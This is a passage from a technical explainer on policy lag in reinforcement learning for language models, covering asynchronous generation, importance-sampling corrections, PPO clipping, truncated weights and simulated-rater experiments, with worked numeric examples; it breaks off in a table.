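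Hu and colleagues instead make one update on the full batch and then discard it, to avoid the extra drift. Their batches are "fresh" because no update has used them before, but the responses are still several updates old because generation and training run at the same time.

### Generating while the trainer works

The one-step schedule in *INTELLECT-3* looks like this if generating a batch and training on it take equally long:

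| Period | Generating machines | Trainer | Lag of the batch in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write batch 0 with $\theta_0$ | Idle | – |
| 2 | Write batch 1 with $\theta_0$ | Uses batch 0 to turn $\theta_0$ into $\theta_1$ | 0 |
| 3 | Write batch 2 with $\theta_1$ | Uses batch 1 to turn $\theta_1$ into $\theta_2$ | 1 |
| 4 | Write batch 3 with $\theta_2$ | Uses batch 2 to turn $\theta_2$ into $\theta_3$ | 1 |

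The lag stays at 1 from the third period on. The trainer finishes four batches in five periods, whereas it would take eight periods if the same two groups of machines strictly alternated.

That comparison overstates the time saved by running generation and training side by side, because a synchronous system needn't divide its machines into two groups. It can use all of them for generation and then all of them for training, which shortens both phases. If the work divided perfectly among the machines, running the two phases side by side would save no time.

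The work doesn't divide perfectly across processors, because a model writes a response one token at a time. For each token, the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory, which limits how fast it can write. More processors let a system write more responses at once, but they don't make any single response finish much sooner. Responses also vary in length. In the reasoning workloads that *DORA* describes, the 99th-percentile response is more than ten times as long as the median, and Lu and colleagues cite cases where the longest is more than 20 times as long as the median. As the short responses finish, processors are only partly used, and then whole machines sit idle until the last response is done.

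Lu and colleagues derive limits on how long a batch takes with and without lag. Let $N$ be the number of responses in a batch, $M$ the number of machines, $g$ the average time to generate a response, $c$ the time to train on one, and $L$ the longest possible generation time. While prompts remain in the queue, every machine is busy, so the queue is empty after at most $Ng/M$. The responses still in progress then need at most $L$ more. Adding the training time gives the synchronous limit:

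$$T_{\text{sync}} \le \frac{N(g+c)}{M} + L$$

If responses may be up to $K$ updates old, the generating machines can work through $K+1$ batches of prompts before they have to wait for stragglers. The wait is then shared among those batches. With the best division of machines between generation and training,

$$T_{\text{async}} \le \frac{N(g+c)}{M} + \frac{L}{K+1}$$

Only the last term differs. Suppose 64 machines handle 512 responses that take one minute each on average and 20 minutes at most, with 15 seconds of training per response. The first term is then 10 minutes. The upper limit on the time per batch is 30 minutes with no lag, 20 minutes at $K=1$, 15 at $K=3$ and 12.5 at $K=7$. Allowing one update of lag saves 10 minutes, while going from three to seven saves only 2.5. These are upper limits, not predictions, but Lu and colleagues found in practice that a small permitted lag often gave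 nearly the full speed-up.

They measured speed-ups of up to 2.24 times on tasks with verifiable rewards and 2.72 times on tasks where the model acts in an environment, using the same number of processors as the synchronous runs. *DORA* reports speed-ups of up to 2.12 times for training overall and 8.2 times for generation alone. These are best cases, measured by the systems' own developers on workloads with long responses. RLHF often gains less. InstructGPT's responses were limited to about 1,000 tokens, and those in the run with four passes to 128, so one slow response couldn't hold up a batch for long. In contrast, *INTELLECT-3* allowed 65,536 tokens for the prompt and response together.

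Training can avoid both the waiting and the lag by starting more responses than the batch needs and dropping those that are still unfinished when it is full. *DORA* argues that this discards the long chains of reasoning and biases the batch towards short responses. The bias also distorts GRPO's advantage estimates.

*DORA* keeps the slow responses and limits their age. The system sends out more prompts than one training step needs, and the trainer starts as soon as enough responses are finished. The others continue with the weights they started with and join a later batch. The generating machines therefore host several versions of the policy at once, up to the bound $K$. The system retires the oldest version only when all its responses have reached the trainer. Because this guarantees a maximum lag, a very slow response can still delay a new version. A larger $K$ makes such delays rarer but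 lets older responses into the batch.

Lag from overlapping work adds to lag from mini-batches. If InstructGPT had used the one-step schedule, each batch would have been eight updates old when the trainer started on it and fifteen updates old at the last mini-batch. This is a lag of 1 if each batch is counted as one version. Asynchronous runs often allow a lag of more than one version. For example, Hu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model at a lag of about 4 and a 30-billion-parameter model at a lag of about 8.

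### New weights in the middle of a response

*INTELLECT-3* deals with slow responses differently. When new weights are ready, the generating machines pause, load them and continue each unfinished response from the token it had reached. One response can thus contain tokens from several policies. If version 10 writes the first $s$ tokens and version 11 writes the rest, the probability of the response under the behaviour policy is

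$$\mu(y \mid x) = \prod_{t \le s} \pi_{\theta_{10}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_{t > s} \pi_{\theta_{11}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

No single set of weights gives this probability. Each token's importance ratio is still well defined if the system records the token's probability when sampling it.

Swapping in new weights during a response reduces the lag of the later tokens. Suppose version 10 starts a response, versions 11 and 12 arrive before it is finished, and the trainer holds version 13 when it uses the response. The three parts have lags of 3, 2 and 1. If version 10 had written the whole response, every token would have had a lag of 3.

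In the actual training run, *INTELLECT-3* discarded any response that more than eight policies had contributed to. A step with 256 prompts and 16 responses per prompt took about 1,500 seconds, and more than twice as long without the swaps.

*DORA* raises two objections to this method. The first is that it requires extra computation. A generating machine stores intermediate results for the text so far in a key-value cache, so that it doesn't have to process everything again for each new token. New weights make these results out of date, and recomputing them takes longer as the text grows. The second is that a response generated by several versions of the model departs from the standard formulation of reinforcement learning and might be of lower quality. The extra computation is easy to demonstrate, but the loss of quality is so far only a possibility. Benchmark scores rose throughout the *INTELLECT-3*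 run, so mixing versions within a response didn't prevent learning, although there was no matching run with one version per response to compare it with.

Keeping one version per response leaves machines increasingly underused as the responses from an old version finish. *DORA* gathers the remaining responses on fewer machines and loads newer weights onto the others. Each response's cache can move with it because the receiving machine has the same weights.

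### Different probabilities from the same weights

The behaviour policy can differ from the current policy even at a lag of zero. Training systems commonly use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute gradients. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different answers. *INTELLECT-3* reports that its two programs could give significantly different token probabilities with identical weights, enough to crash a run after several days if nothing corrected for it.

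If each token's probability is off by about 1%, as often too high as too low, the errors partly cancel, but over 10,000 tokens they still typically change the probability of the whole response by a factor of about 2.7. The mismatch can be larger in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and a rounding difference can change which ones. In one run, Hu and colleagues recorded which subnetworks processed each token during generation and used the same ones in the trainer.

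They also warn against using the old weights to recompute the "old" probabilities in the trainer, because the trainer's software may assign different probabilities from those the generating program used to draw the tokens. They store the original probabilities with each response instead.

People tolerate this mismatch because software built only for generation is much faster at it. A mismatch in decoding settings brings no such gain. If the system generates at temperature 0.7 while the trainer assumes 1, the two tokens in the earlier example are sampled at 88/12 instead of 80/20. Their importance ratios are then about 0.91 and 1.65. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this by sampling at temperature 1. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens cause a worse problem, because reweighting can't recover responses that never appear in the batch.

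### Whether an older policy is ever better

All of these causes are side effects of saving time or of careless settings. But *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) gives a game-theoretic argument for using an older or averaged policy on purpose.

Their method replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. The aim is a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy, known as a Nash equilibrium. For each prompt, the current policy writes a response $y$ and a rival policy writes $y'$. The update multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ by

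$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty.

The simplest opponent is the current policy itself, but self-play can cycle. Suppose people on the whole prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A policy that mostly writes A learns to write C because C beats A, then B because B beats C, and then A again. The average of all these policies can settle at the equilibrium while the latest one keeps changing. A classical method called fictitious play therefore trains against the average of all past opponents, but storing every past version of a language model is impractical.

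Munos and colleagues use a cheaper rival, a blend of the current policy and the reference policy:

$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1-\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the reference policy, not the penalty coefficient. If the current policy splits two tokens 80/20 and the reference policy splits them 50/50, a blend with $\beta = 0.125$ splits them 77/23. The paper proves that an idealised version of the algorithm converges to the equilibrium of the game with the KL penalty. After $T$ steps, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. The proof assumes that each response's probability can change independently, which isn't true of a neural network.

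In a summarisation experiment judged by a large language model, the policy trained against the light blend beat the self-play policy in 59.2% of comparisons. The win rate was only 50.4% at $\beta = 0.25$ and 54.5% at 0.375, so the benefit didn't vary smoothly with the blend. The researchers also trained two policies against a rival whose weights were a moving average of the policy's past weights, which is much closer to ordinary lag. These won only 44.5% and 36.2% of comparisons with the self-play policy.

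Even the favourable result isn't evidence for training on old responses, because the update changes the probability of a response sampled from the current policy. Only the rival's response comes from the blend, so the standard of comparison is older but the policy gradient is still on-policy.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a more direct test in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. Their loss widens the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the reference policy, until it reaches a set target. Online IPO samples both responses from the current policy, while IPO-MD samples both from the blend of the current and reference policies. IPO-MD is off-policy because it trains on both of those samples.

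Calandriello and colleagues tuned each version separately and trained it with three random seeds. Over nine pairings of 2,000 prompts each, the judge preferred online IPO in 51.5% of comparisons, with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points. They call the two versions statistically indistinguishable. The separate tuning may explain part of the difference from the earlier result, since Munos and colleagues used the same settings for all their game-based methods and say that this could matter.

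The comparison covers one summarisation task and a 770-million-parameter policy, so it doesn't rule out a benefit elsewhere, for instance where preferences really are cyclic. It also tests a blend with the reference policy, which changes the samples differently from a delay of a few updates. Still, neither experiment suggests that lag is useful in itself. In most systems, developers accept it to get more updates per response and less idle hardware.

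## Correcting for an older policy's samples

Importance sampling lets the trainer estimate the current policy's gradient from the behaviour policy's responses. It gives more weight to responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the behaviour policy, and less weight to those that are less likely.

### Reweighting a batch

Take any quantity $f(y)$ that depends on the response. Multiplying and dividing by the behaviour policy's probability gives

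$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \mu(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}[\rho(y)\, f(y)], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}$$

This works only if the behaviour policy gives some probability to every response that the current policy can write. Setting $f$ to the score times the gradient of the log-probability turns the identity into a policy gradient that uses old responses:

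$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[\rho(y)\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Ackermann and colleagues apply the same identity to the reward model's loss.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 0. The behaviour policy writes each half the time, while the current policy writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. In a large batch of old responses the average reward is 0.5, which is right for the behaviour policy and wrong for the current one. The importance ratios are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B, and the weighted average is

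$$0.5 \times 1.6 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0 = 0.8$$

This is the current policy's expected reward, even though the current policy hasn't written anything.

Unequal weights usually make an average noisier, because a few responses count for more than the rest. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted responses would be as informative as $n$ responses with weights $w_i$:

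$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size is $n$ when the weights are equal and close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the others. In the example, the weights 1.6 and 0.4 average 1 and their squares average $(2.56 + 0.16)/2 = 1.36$, so the effective sample size is 1/1.36 of the batch, or about 74%.

That figure is a rule of thumb, since it doesn't account for the rewards. If the trainer subtracts a baseline of 0.8 from the rewards, the weighted values are $1.6 \times 0.2 = 0.32$ for A and $0.4 \times (-0.8) = -0.32$ for B. Their variance is 0.10, compared with 0.16 for responses from the current policy. The old batch is more informative here because it contains more examples of B, which the current policy rarely writes.

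In a small batch the weights may not average 1. If ten responses include six As and four Bs, the weighted average is 0.96. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by ten gives 9.6/11.2 = 0.86, which is closer to 0.8. In *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) describe this self-normalised estimator and note that it removes the need for a baseline. The estimator has a small bias, which shrinks as the batch grows.

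### Long responses

A real response has hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its importance ratio is the product of their ratios. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the response has a ratio of $1.02^{200} \approx 52$. If the other 63 responses in the batch have ratios of 1, the effective sample size is about 5 instead of 64.

It isn't far-fetched for all the tokens to shift in the same direction, because an update with a positive advantage pushes up every token of a response. But ratios that fall randomly above and below 1 also cause trouble eventually. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, show that if the tokens' ratios are independent, the variance of their product is

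$$\mathrm{Var}(\rho) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 + \chi_t^2) - 1$$

where $\chi_t^2$ is the variance of the ratio at token $t$. The ratios average 1 under the behaviour policy, so the effective share of a large batch is $1/(1+\mathrm{Var}(\rho))$. A typical deviation of 2% per token means $\chi_t^2 = 0.0004$. The effective share is then 92% for 200-token responses, 67% for 1,000 tokens and under 2% for 10,000.

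### One ratio per token

The gradient of a response's log-probability has one term per token. For the term at token $t$, the response's ratio splits into three factors:

$$\rho(y) = \underbrace{\prod_{j<t} \rho_j}_{\text{text before}} \times \underbrace{\rho_t}_{\text{this token}} \times \underbrace{\prod_{j>t} \rho_j}_{\text{text after}}$$

PPO and GRPO keep only the middle factor. In the 200-token example, this gives each token a weight of 1.02 instead of 52. But the weight no longer reflects how often the current policy would reach that token or how it would continue from there.

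*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) illustrates the missing prefix correction with a two-token example. Suppose the behaviour policy starts half its responses with a certain word and the current policy starts only 5% of its own that way. Both policies assign the same probabilities to the token after that word, so that token has a ratio of exactly 1 and counts in full, although the current policy would reach it a tenth as often.

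Training with token-level ratios therefore maximises a surrogate objective that approximates the true one. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the approximation as

$$J(\pi_\theta) \approx J(\mu) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[r(x,y) \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\Big]$$

A two-token example shows how accurate the surrogate is. A response earns a reward of 1 if both tokens are A and 0 otherwise. The behaviour policy picks A half the time at each position, so its expected reward is 0.25. If the current policy picks A 55% of the time, the true expected reward is $0.55^2 = 0.3025$. The probability ratio for AA is 1.1 at each token, so the surrogate gives $0.25 + 0.25 \times (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.30$, an error of 0.0025. If the current policy picks A 80% of the time, the true value is 0.64 and the surrogate gives 0.55, an error of 0.09. A shift in probability six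 times as large makes the error 36 times as large.

### The trust-region bound

The surrogate's error grows with the square of the change in the policy, while the improvement from a good update grows roughly in proportion to the change. A small enough update in a good direction therefore improves the true objective despite the missing factors. Kakade and Langford proved a version of this in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002) for mixtures, where a new policy chooses each action with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy chooses otherwise. Their guarantee allows only tiny steps. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and an average advantage of 0.1 for the new policy's choices, the new policy chooses one action in 4,000 at their recommended $\alpha$.

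Neural networks aren't updated by mixing in this way, so Schulman, Levine and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies. In the notation used here, their bound is

$$J(\pi_\theta) \ge L_\mu(\pi_\theta) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \alpha^2, \qquad \alpha = \max_s \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |\pi_\theta(a \mid s) - \mu(a \mid s)|$$

$L_\mu$ is the surrogate, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible absolute value of the advantage. $\alpha$ is the total variation distance between the two policies at the state where they differ most. For example, the distance between a 50/50 choice and an 80/20 choice is 0.3. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

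Language-model training normally has no discount. With $\gamma = 1$ the denominator is zero, so *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives bounds that depend on the length of the response instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the classical form for rewards between 0 and 1:

$$|\text{error}| \le 2T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 \le T(T-1)\,\delta$$

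where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\delta$ is the largest KL divergence between the policies' next-token probabilities after any prefix. For the two-token example, the first bound gives 0.01 and 0.36, four times the actual errors.

With $\delta = 0.0001$, the second bound is 0.16 for a 40-token summary. It reaches 1, the whole range of rewards, at about 100 tokens. At 4,096 tokens it is 1,677, far too large to guarantee an improvement. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds, but even their best ones are between 4 and 8 at this length and divergence.

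These are worst cases, and real differences between policies may be concentrated in a few places. Hu and colleagues use a bound that adds up the largest divergence at each position before squaring:

$$|J(\pi_\theta) - L_\mu(\pi_\theta)| \le 2A_{\max}\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\Big)^2$$

If only ten positions differ, by 0.007 each, the error is at most about 1% of the largest advantage, however long the response is. But for a long response with small differences everywhere, theory gives no useful guarantee, so only experiments can justify token-level ratios.

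Schulman, Levine and colleagues found that the penalty in the theorem would make steps very small, so in the original trust-region method they instead maximised the surrogate under a limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. This limit set the region in which they trusted the approximation. PPO replaced that constrained problem with something simpler to program.

### PPO's clip

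Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, proposed to maximise

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, which is 0.8 or 1.2 when $\epsilon = 0.2$. The effect of a ratio outside the range depends on the sign of the advantage. The table uses the advantages of the two beach summaries, +0.5 and −0.6.

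| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.3 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.60 (clipped) | None |
| +0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 (unclipped) | Makes the token more likely |
| −0.6 | 1.3 | −0.78 | −0.72 | −0.78 (unclipped) | Makes the token less likely |
| −0.6 | 0.7 | −0.42 | −0.48 | −0.48 (clipped) | None |

In the first and last rows, the policy has already moved in the direction indicated by the advantage. The clipped term is constant, so the token contributes no gradient. In the middle rows, the policy has moved in the opposite direction, and the token still contributes a gradient, which pushes the policy back.

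The clip removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it has left the range 0.8 to 1.2. It doesn't keep the ratio within that range, though people often describe it that way. If a token's ratio reaches 1.3, the clip doesn't pull it back to 1.2, and because all tokens share the network's weights, gradients from other tokens can push that token's ratio up to 1.5. A single large step can also take a ratio from 1.1 to 1.5, because the gradient stays at full strength until the ratio passes 1.2.

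The clip also has no effect on the first update if the responses come from exactly the current policy, because every ratio is then 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. In the InstructGPT run, the clip could therefore affect only the last seven of the eight mini-batches in each round.

Schulman and colleagues compared the clip with alternatives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The clip averaged 0.82 at $\epsilon = 0.2$, 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best KL penalty averaged 0.74. With neither a clip nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because the policy ended far below random on one task. The networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the results are weak evidence about the right $\epsilon$ for a language model, but they do show that repeated updates on one batch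 can make a policy much worse when nothing restrains them.

The third row of the table has a weakness, because the clip doesn't limit a large ratio when the advantage is negative. That makes sense if training raised the token's probability by mistake, but Li and colleagues point out that a mismatch between the generating program and the trainer can also make the ratio large. If a mixture-of-experts model sends a token through different subnetworks in the two programs, the token might get a probability of 0.1% in the generating program and 90% in the trainer. The ratio is then 900, so numerical noise in one token can dominate the batch.

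### Behaviour policy and proximal policy

In asynchronous training, a ratio can be outside the clip range before the trainer has made any updates on the batch. Suppose the behaviour policy gave a token a probability of 0.20, and updates on other batches have since raised it to 0.30, so the ratio starts at 1.5. If the token has a positive advantage, PPO gives it no gradient.

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, trace this to PPO's use of one old policy for two purposes. The importance ratio needs the policy that generated the data. The clip needs a recent policy from which to measure the size of the update, and it doesn't matter whether that policy generated anything. They call the recent one the proximal policy and separate the two:

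$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}\, \min\big(q_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(q_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\Big], \qquad q_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

The product of the two ratios is the usual importance ratio, $\pi_\theta/\mu$. In the example, suppose the proximal policy uses the weights from the start of the current training step, and later mini-batches in that step raise the token's probability from 0.30 to 0.33. The first ratio is 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 and stays fixed during the step. The second is 0.33/0.30 = 1.1, which is within the clip range, so the token contributes with its full weight of 1.5 × 1.1 = 1.65. Using only the second ratio would also keep the token, but its weight would be 1.1, which is too small by a factor of 1.5.

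Hilton and colleagues tested this on the 16 video games of the Procgen benchmark. They held back data for a fixed number of iterations, each of 65,536 game steps, before training on it. When they used the recent policy for both purposes, the importance ratios were wrong and even a little delay made training highly unstable. Using the behaviour policy for both slowed learning at short delays. The decoupled objective lost little performance until the data was about eight iterations old. At very long delays, measuring updates from the behaviour policy had an advantage because the extra restraint kept training stable.

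Hilton and colleagues used a moving average of the network's weights as the proximal policy to avoid storing many past versions of the network. They could set the average's effective age by choosing how quickly the influence of old weights decays.

In language-model training, the split can also separate policy lag from the mismatch between programs. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, take as the proximal policy the trainer's own version of the weights that generated the response:

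$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{same weights, two programs}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{same program, two sets of weights}}$$

The two factors need different limits. A mismatch between programs is an error in either direction, so a symmetric limit around 1 suits it, while PPO's clip depends on the sign of the advantage. Separating the factors requires probabilities under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but the trainer may have discarded the weights for $\pi_{\text{old}}$ by the time a slow response arrives. Keeping snapshots uses memory, running a second model requires more hardware, and pausing generation to compute the probabilities before each update slows training.

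Guan and colleagues prove that constructing a proximal policy by interpolating between the behaviour policy and the current one only moves the clip range. If the proximal policy is halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale, the second ratio is the square root of $\pi_\theta/\mu$, so clipping it at 0.8 and 1.2 is the same as clipping $\pi_\theta/\mu$ at 0.64 and 1.44.

### Truncated weights

PPO's clip can remove a token from the update altogether. Truncated importance weights keep every token but cap its weight at a constant $c$:

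$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\Big[\sum_t \min(\rho_t, c)\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The trainer treats the capped weight as a constant when computing the gradient. For a token with a ratio of 1.5 and a positive advantage, PPO at $\epsilon = 0.2$ gives a weight of zero, while truncation at $c = 1.2$ gives a weight of 1.2.

The cap introduces bias because it underweights the responses whose probability has risen most under the current policy. In the opening example, capping the weight of response A at 1.2 lowers the estimated reward from the correct 0.8 to 0.6, but it also reduces the variance per response from 0.64 to 0.36. The methods Lu and colleagues implemented include two variants. CISPO also sets a minimum weight. TOPR caps the weights of low-reward responses and gives high-reward responses a weight of 1, regardless of their ratio.

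### Ratios for whole responses

Clipping can also make whole-response ratios usable by controlling their variance. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) keeps clipping for this reason, and argues for whole-response ratios with an example of two responses that share an opening and then diverge. Token-level ratios are identical on the shared tokens, even if the current policy now strongly prefers one of the continuations. A whole-response ratio takes the continuation into account.

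GSPO, another method from the GRPO family, takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, $\rho(y)^{1/T}$, and clips that. If each of 200 tokens has a ratio of 1.02, the geometric mean is 1.02, whereas the product is about 52. This solves the numerical problem, but the geometric mean is no longer the weight the identity requires, so the estimate is biased.

Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying the ratios only up to the current token. If the advantage depends only on the text so far, the ratios of later tokens add variance without correcting anything, because they average 1 whatever came before. Their proof needs this condition, but their practical method doesn't meet it, because its GRPO-style advantage is computed from the finished response and so depends on what the behaviour policy wrote after the current token. The method still had the best average accuracy on their mathematics benchmarks,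 ahead of GRPO and GSPO. The product of the ratios also varies more as the text grows, so they widen the clip range with the square root of the token's position.

The table gives the weight on token 100 of a 200-token response if every token's ratio is 1.02.

| Ratio | Weight | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| This token only | 1.02 | Omits changes in the text before and after | Low |
| All tokens so far | 7.2 | None, if the advantage reflects the current policy's continuations | Grows along the response |
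| Whole response | 52 | None | Grows with length, often enormous |
| Geometric mean over the response | 1.02 | Differs from the exact ratio | Low |
| Whole response, truncated at 2 | 2 | Underweights responses that have become much more likely | Limited by the cap |

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) states that the whole-response ratio gives an unbiased gradient of the true expected reward, while the token-level ratio gives an unbiased gradient of the surrogate objective.

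Li and colleagues use token-level ratios but discard a whole response if the two policies' next-token distributions differ by more than a set KL divergence at any position. They argue that removing only the token at that position would leave the rest of the response just as unrepresentative. However, this rule discards long responses more often. If one token in 10,000 exceeds the limit at random, 98% of 200-token responses are kept, but only 37% of 10,000-token ones.

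### Old continuations in the advantage

Even when the weight is correct, the advantage it multiplies may be out of date. Suppose the behaviour policy wrote a summary with a good opening and a bad ending, and the current policy has since learned to avoid such endings. The opening still gets a low advantage because of the bad ending. *COPC* calls this advantage staleness.

The paper's remedy keeps PPO's critic but weights the later changes in its predictions by their clipped importance ratios. The three-token summary from the section on advantages had changes of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.3, which gave its first token an advantage of 0.5 at $\lambda = 1$. If the second and third tokens have ratios of 1.2 and 0.9, the advantage becomes

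$$0.3 + 1.2 \times (-0.1) + 0.9 \times 0.3 = 0.45$$

The two corrections interact. Write $\Delta_t$ for the error in a token's weight and $e_t$ for the error in its advantage. The error in their product is

$$(\rho_t + \Delta_t)(A_t + e_t) - \rho_t A_t = \Delta_t A_t + \rho_t e_t + \Delta_t e_t$$

The last term can add to the other two or partly cancel them, so making one correction more accurate can make the whole update less accurate. Weighting a sample also multiplies the variance of the noise in its advantage by the square of the weight, so a weight of 1.6 multiplies that variance by 2.56.

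### The case against importance weights

In practice, a developer might do better without importance weights, and some objectives omit them. Ignoring the lag adds little bias when the two policies are close, and when they are far apart, the weights are so uneven that the corrected gradient may be mostly noise.

The two-response example shows when the objection holds. The table gives the expected squared error of the estimated reward, which is the squared bias plus the variance. In the last two columns, the trainer subtracts a baseline of 0.8 before weighting and adds it back afterwards.

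| Weights | 4 responses | 64 responses | 4 responses, with baseline | 64 responses, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.153 | 0.094 | 0.153 | 0.094 |
| Exact | 0.160 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.002 |
| Truncated at 1.2 | 0.130 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

With four responses and no baseline, ignoring the lag works slightly better than correcting for it exactly, which is consistent with the objection, and truncating the weights works better than either. With 64 responses, exact weights are clearly best, because averaging over more responses reduces noise but not bias. With a good baseline, both exact and truncated weights are far better than no correction, even with four responses. Real training uses larger batches than this example, but also much longer responses and only an estimated baseline, so the example can't show which effect is larger in practice.

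*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar answer to the objection for the mismatch between the training and inference programs. Exact weights are unbiased for the token-level surrogate, but their variance comes mainly from the few largest ratios. Limiting those ratios removes much of the variance and adds a modest bias, so the paper treats choosing the limit as the main problem. PPO's clip only partly solves it because it doesn't limit large ratios when the advantage is negative, whereas truncation caps them whatever the advantage's sign.

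A single limit for all tokens may be too crude. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios*, found that ratios naturally move further from 1 where the policy spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, so a fixed limit discards useful updates there. Where the policy puts nearly all its probability on one token, it occasionally samples a very unlikely one, and a tiny numerical error then changes the ratio a great deal. If the two programs give such a token probabilities of 0.1% and 0.3%, the ratio is 3 or 1/3. The same difference of 0.2 percentage points at a probability of 50% changes the ratio by only 0.4%.

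Zhao and colleagues therefore keep a token only if

$$\frac{(\ln \rho_t)^2}{H_t + \varepsilon} \le \tau$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the behaviour policy's next-token probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant and $\tau$ sets the strictness. With $\tau = 0.04$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, a token with a ratio of 1.2 passes at an entropy of 1, where the limit is about 1.22, and fails at an entropy of 0.25, where it is about 1.11.

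## Experiments on how old the samples may be

Only training runs can show how much lag is safe for long responses. Comparing lags means judging many policies at many points in training, and having people read all that output would be slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often have a model judge the responses instead.

### Simulated raters

Researchers train a large reward model on human preference pairs and use it as a simulated rater, whose preferences are correct by definition within the experiment. They discard the human labels, relabel the pairs with this model, and train a smaller reward model on the new labels. They then train a policy against the smaller model, as in ordinary RLHF. Finally, they use the large model to compare the policy's responses with a fixed set of baseline responses.

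*Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used a 6.7-billion-parameter rater for policies of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used an 11-billion-parameter rater and mostly 770-million-parameter policies. The rater takes little compute to run, so it could judge each policy on 2,048 prompts.

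An experiment of this kind can show whether one way of training satisfies a given rater better than another, but not whether people would like the result. Simulated raters are also more consistent than people. Noukhovitch and colleagues' rater always labels the summary it scores higher as the better one, whereas human labellers often disagree, so the small reward model learns from less noisy labels than people would provide.

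The rater learned from people's comparisons of existing responses, so it is also less reliable when a policy starts writing something quite different. It then has to extrapolate and may make the same mistakes as the small model that learned from its labels, in which case the experiment counts a shared mistake as an improvement. Comparisons between policies that have moved about equally far are therefore more trustworthy than the win rates themselves.

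### PPO with 1 to 64 mini-batches per round

Noukhovitch and colleagues used the Reddit summarisation task from Stiennon and colleagues. Each of their PPO runs made 256 updates on mini-batches of 512 summaries, about 131,000 summaries in all. They varied $N$, the number of mini-batches the policy generated in each round before training on them.

| $N$ | Rounds of generation | Average lag | Lag at the last update of a round |
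|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 0 | 0 |
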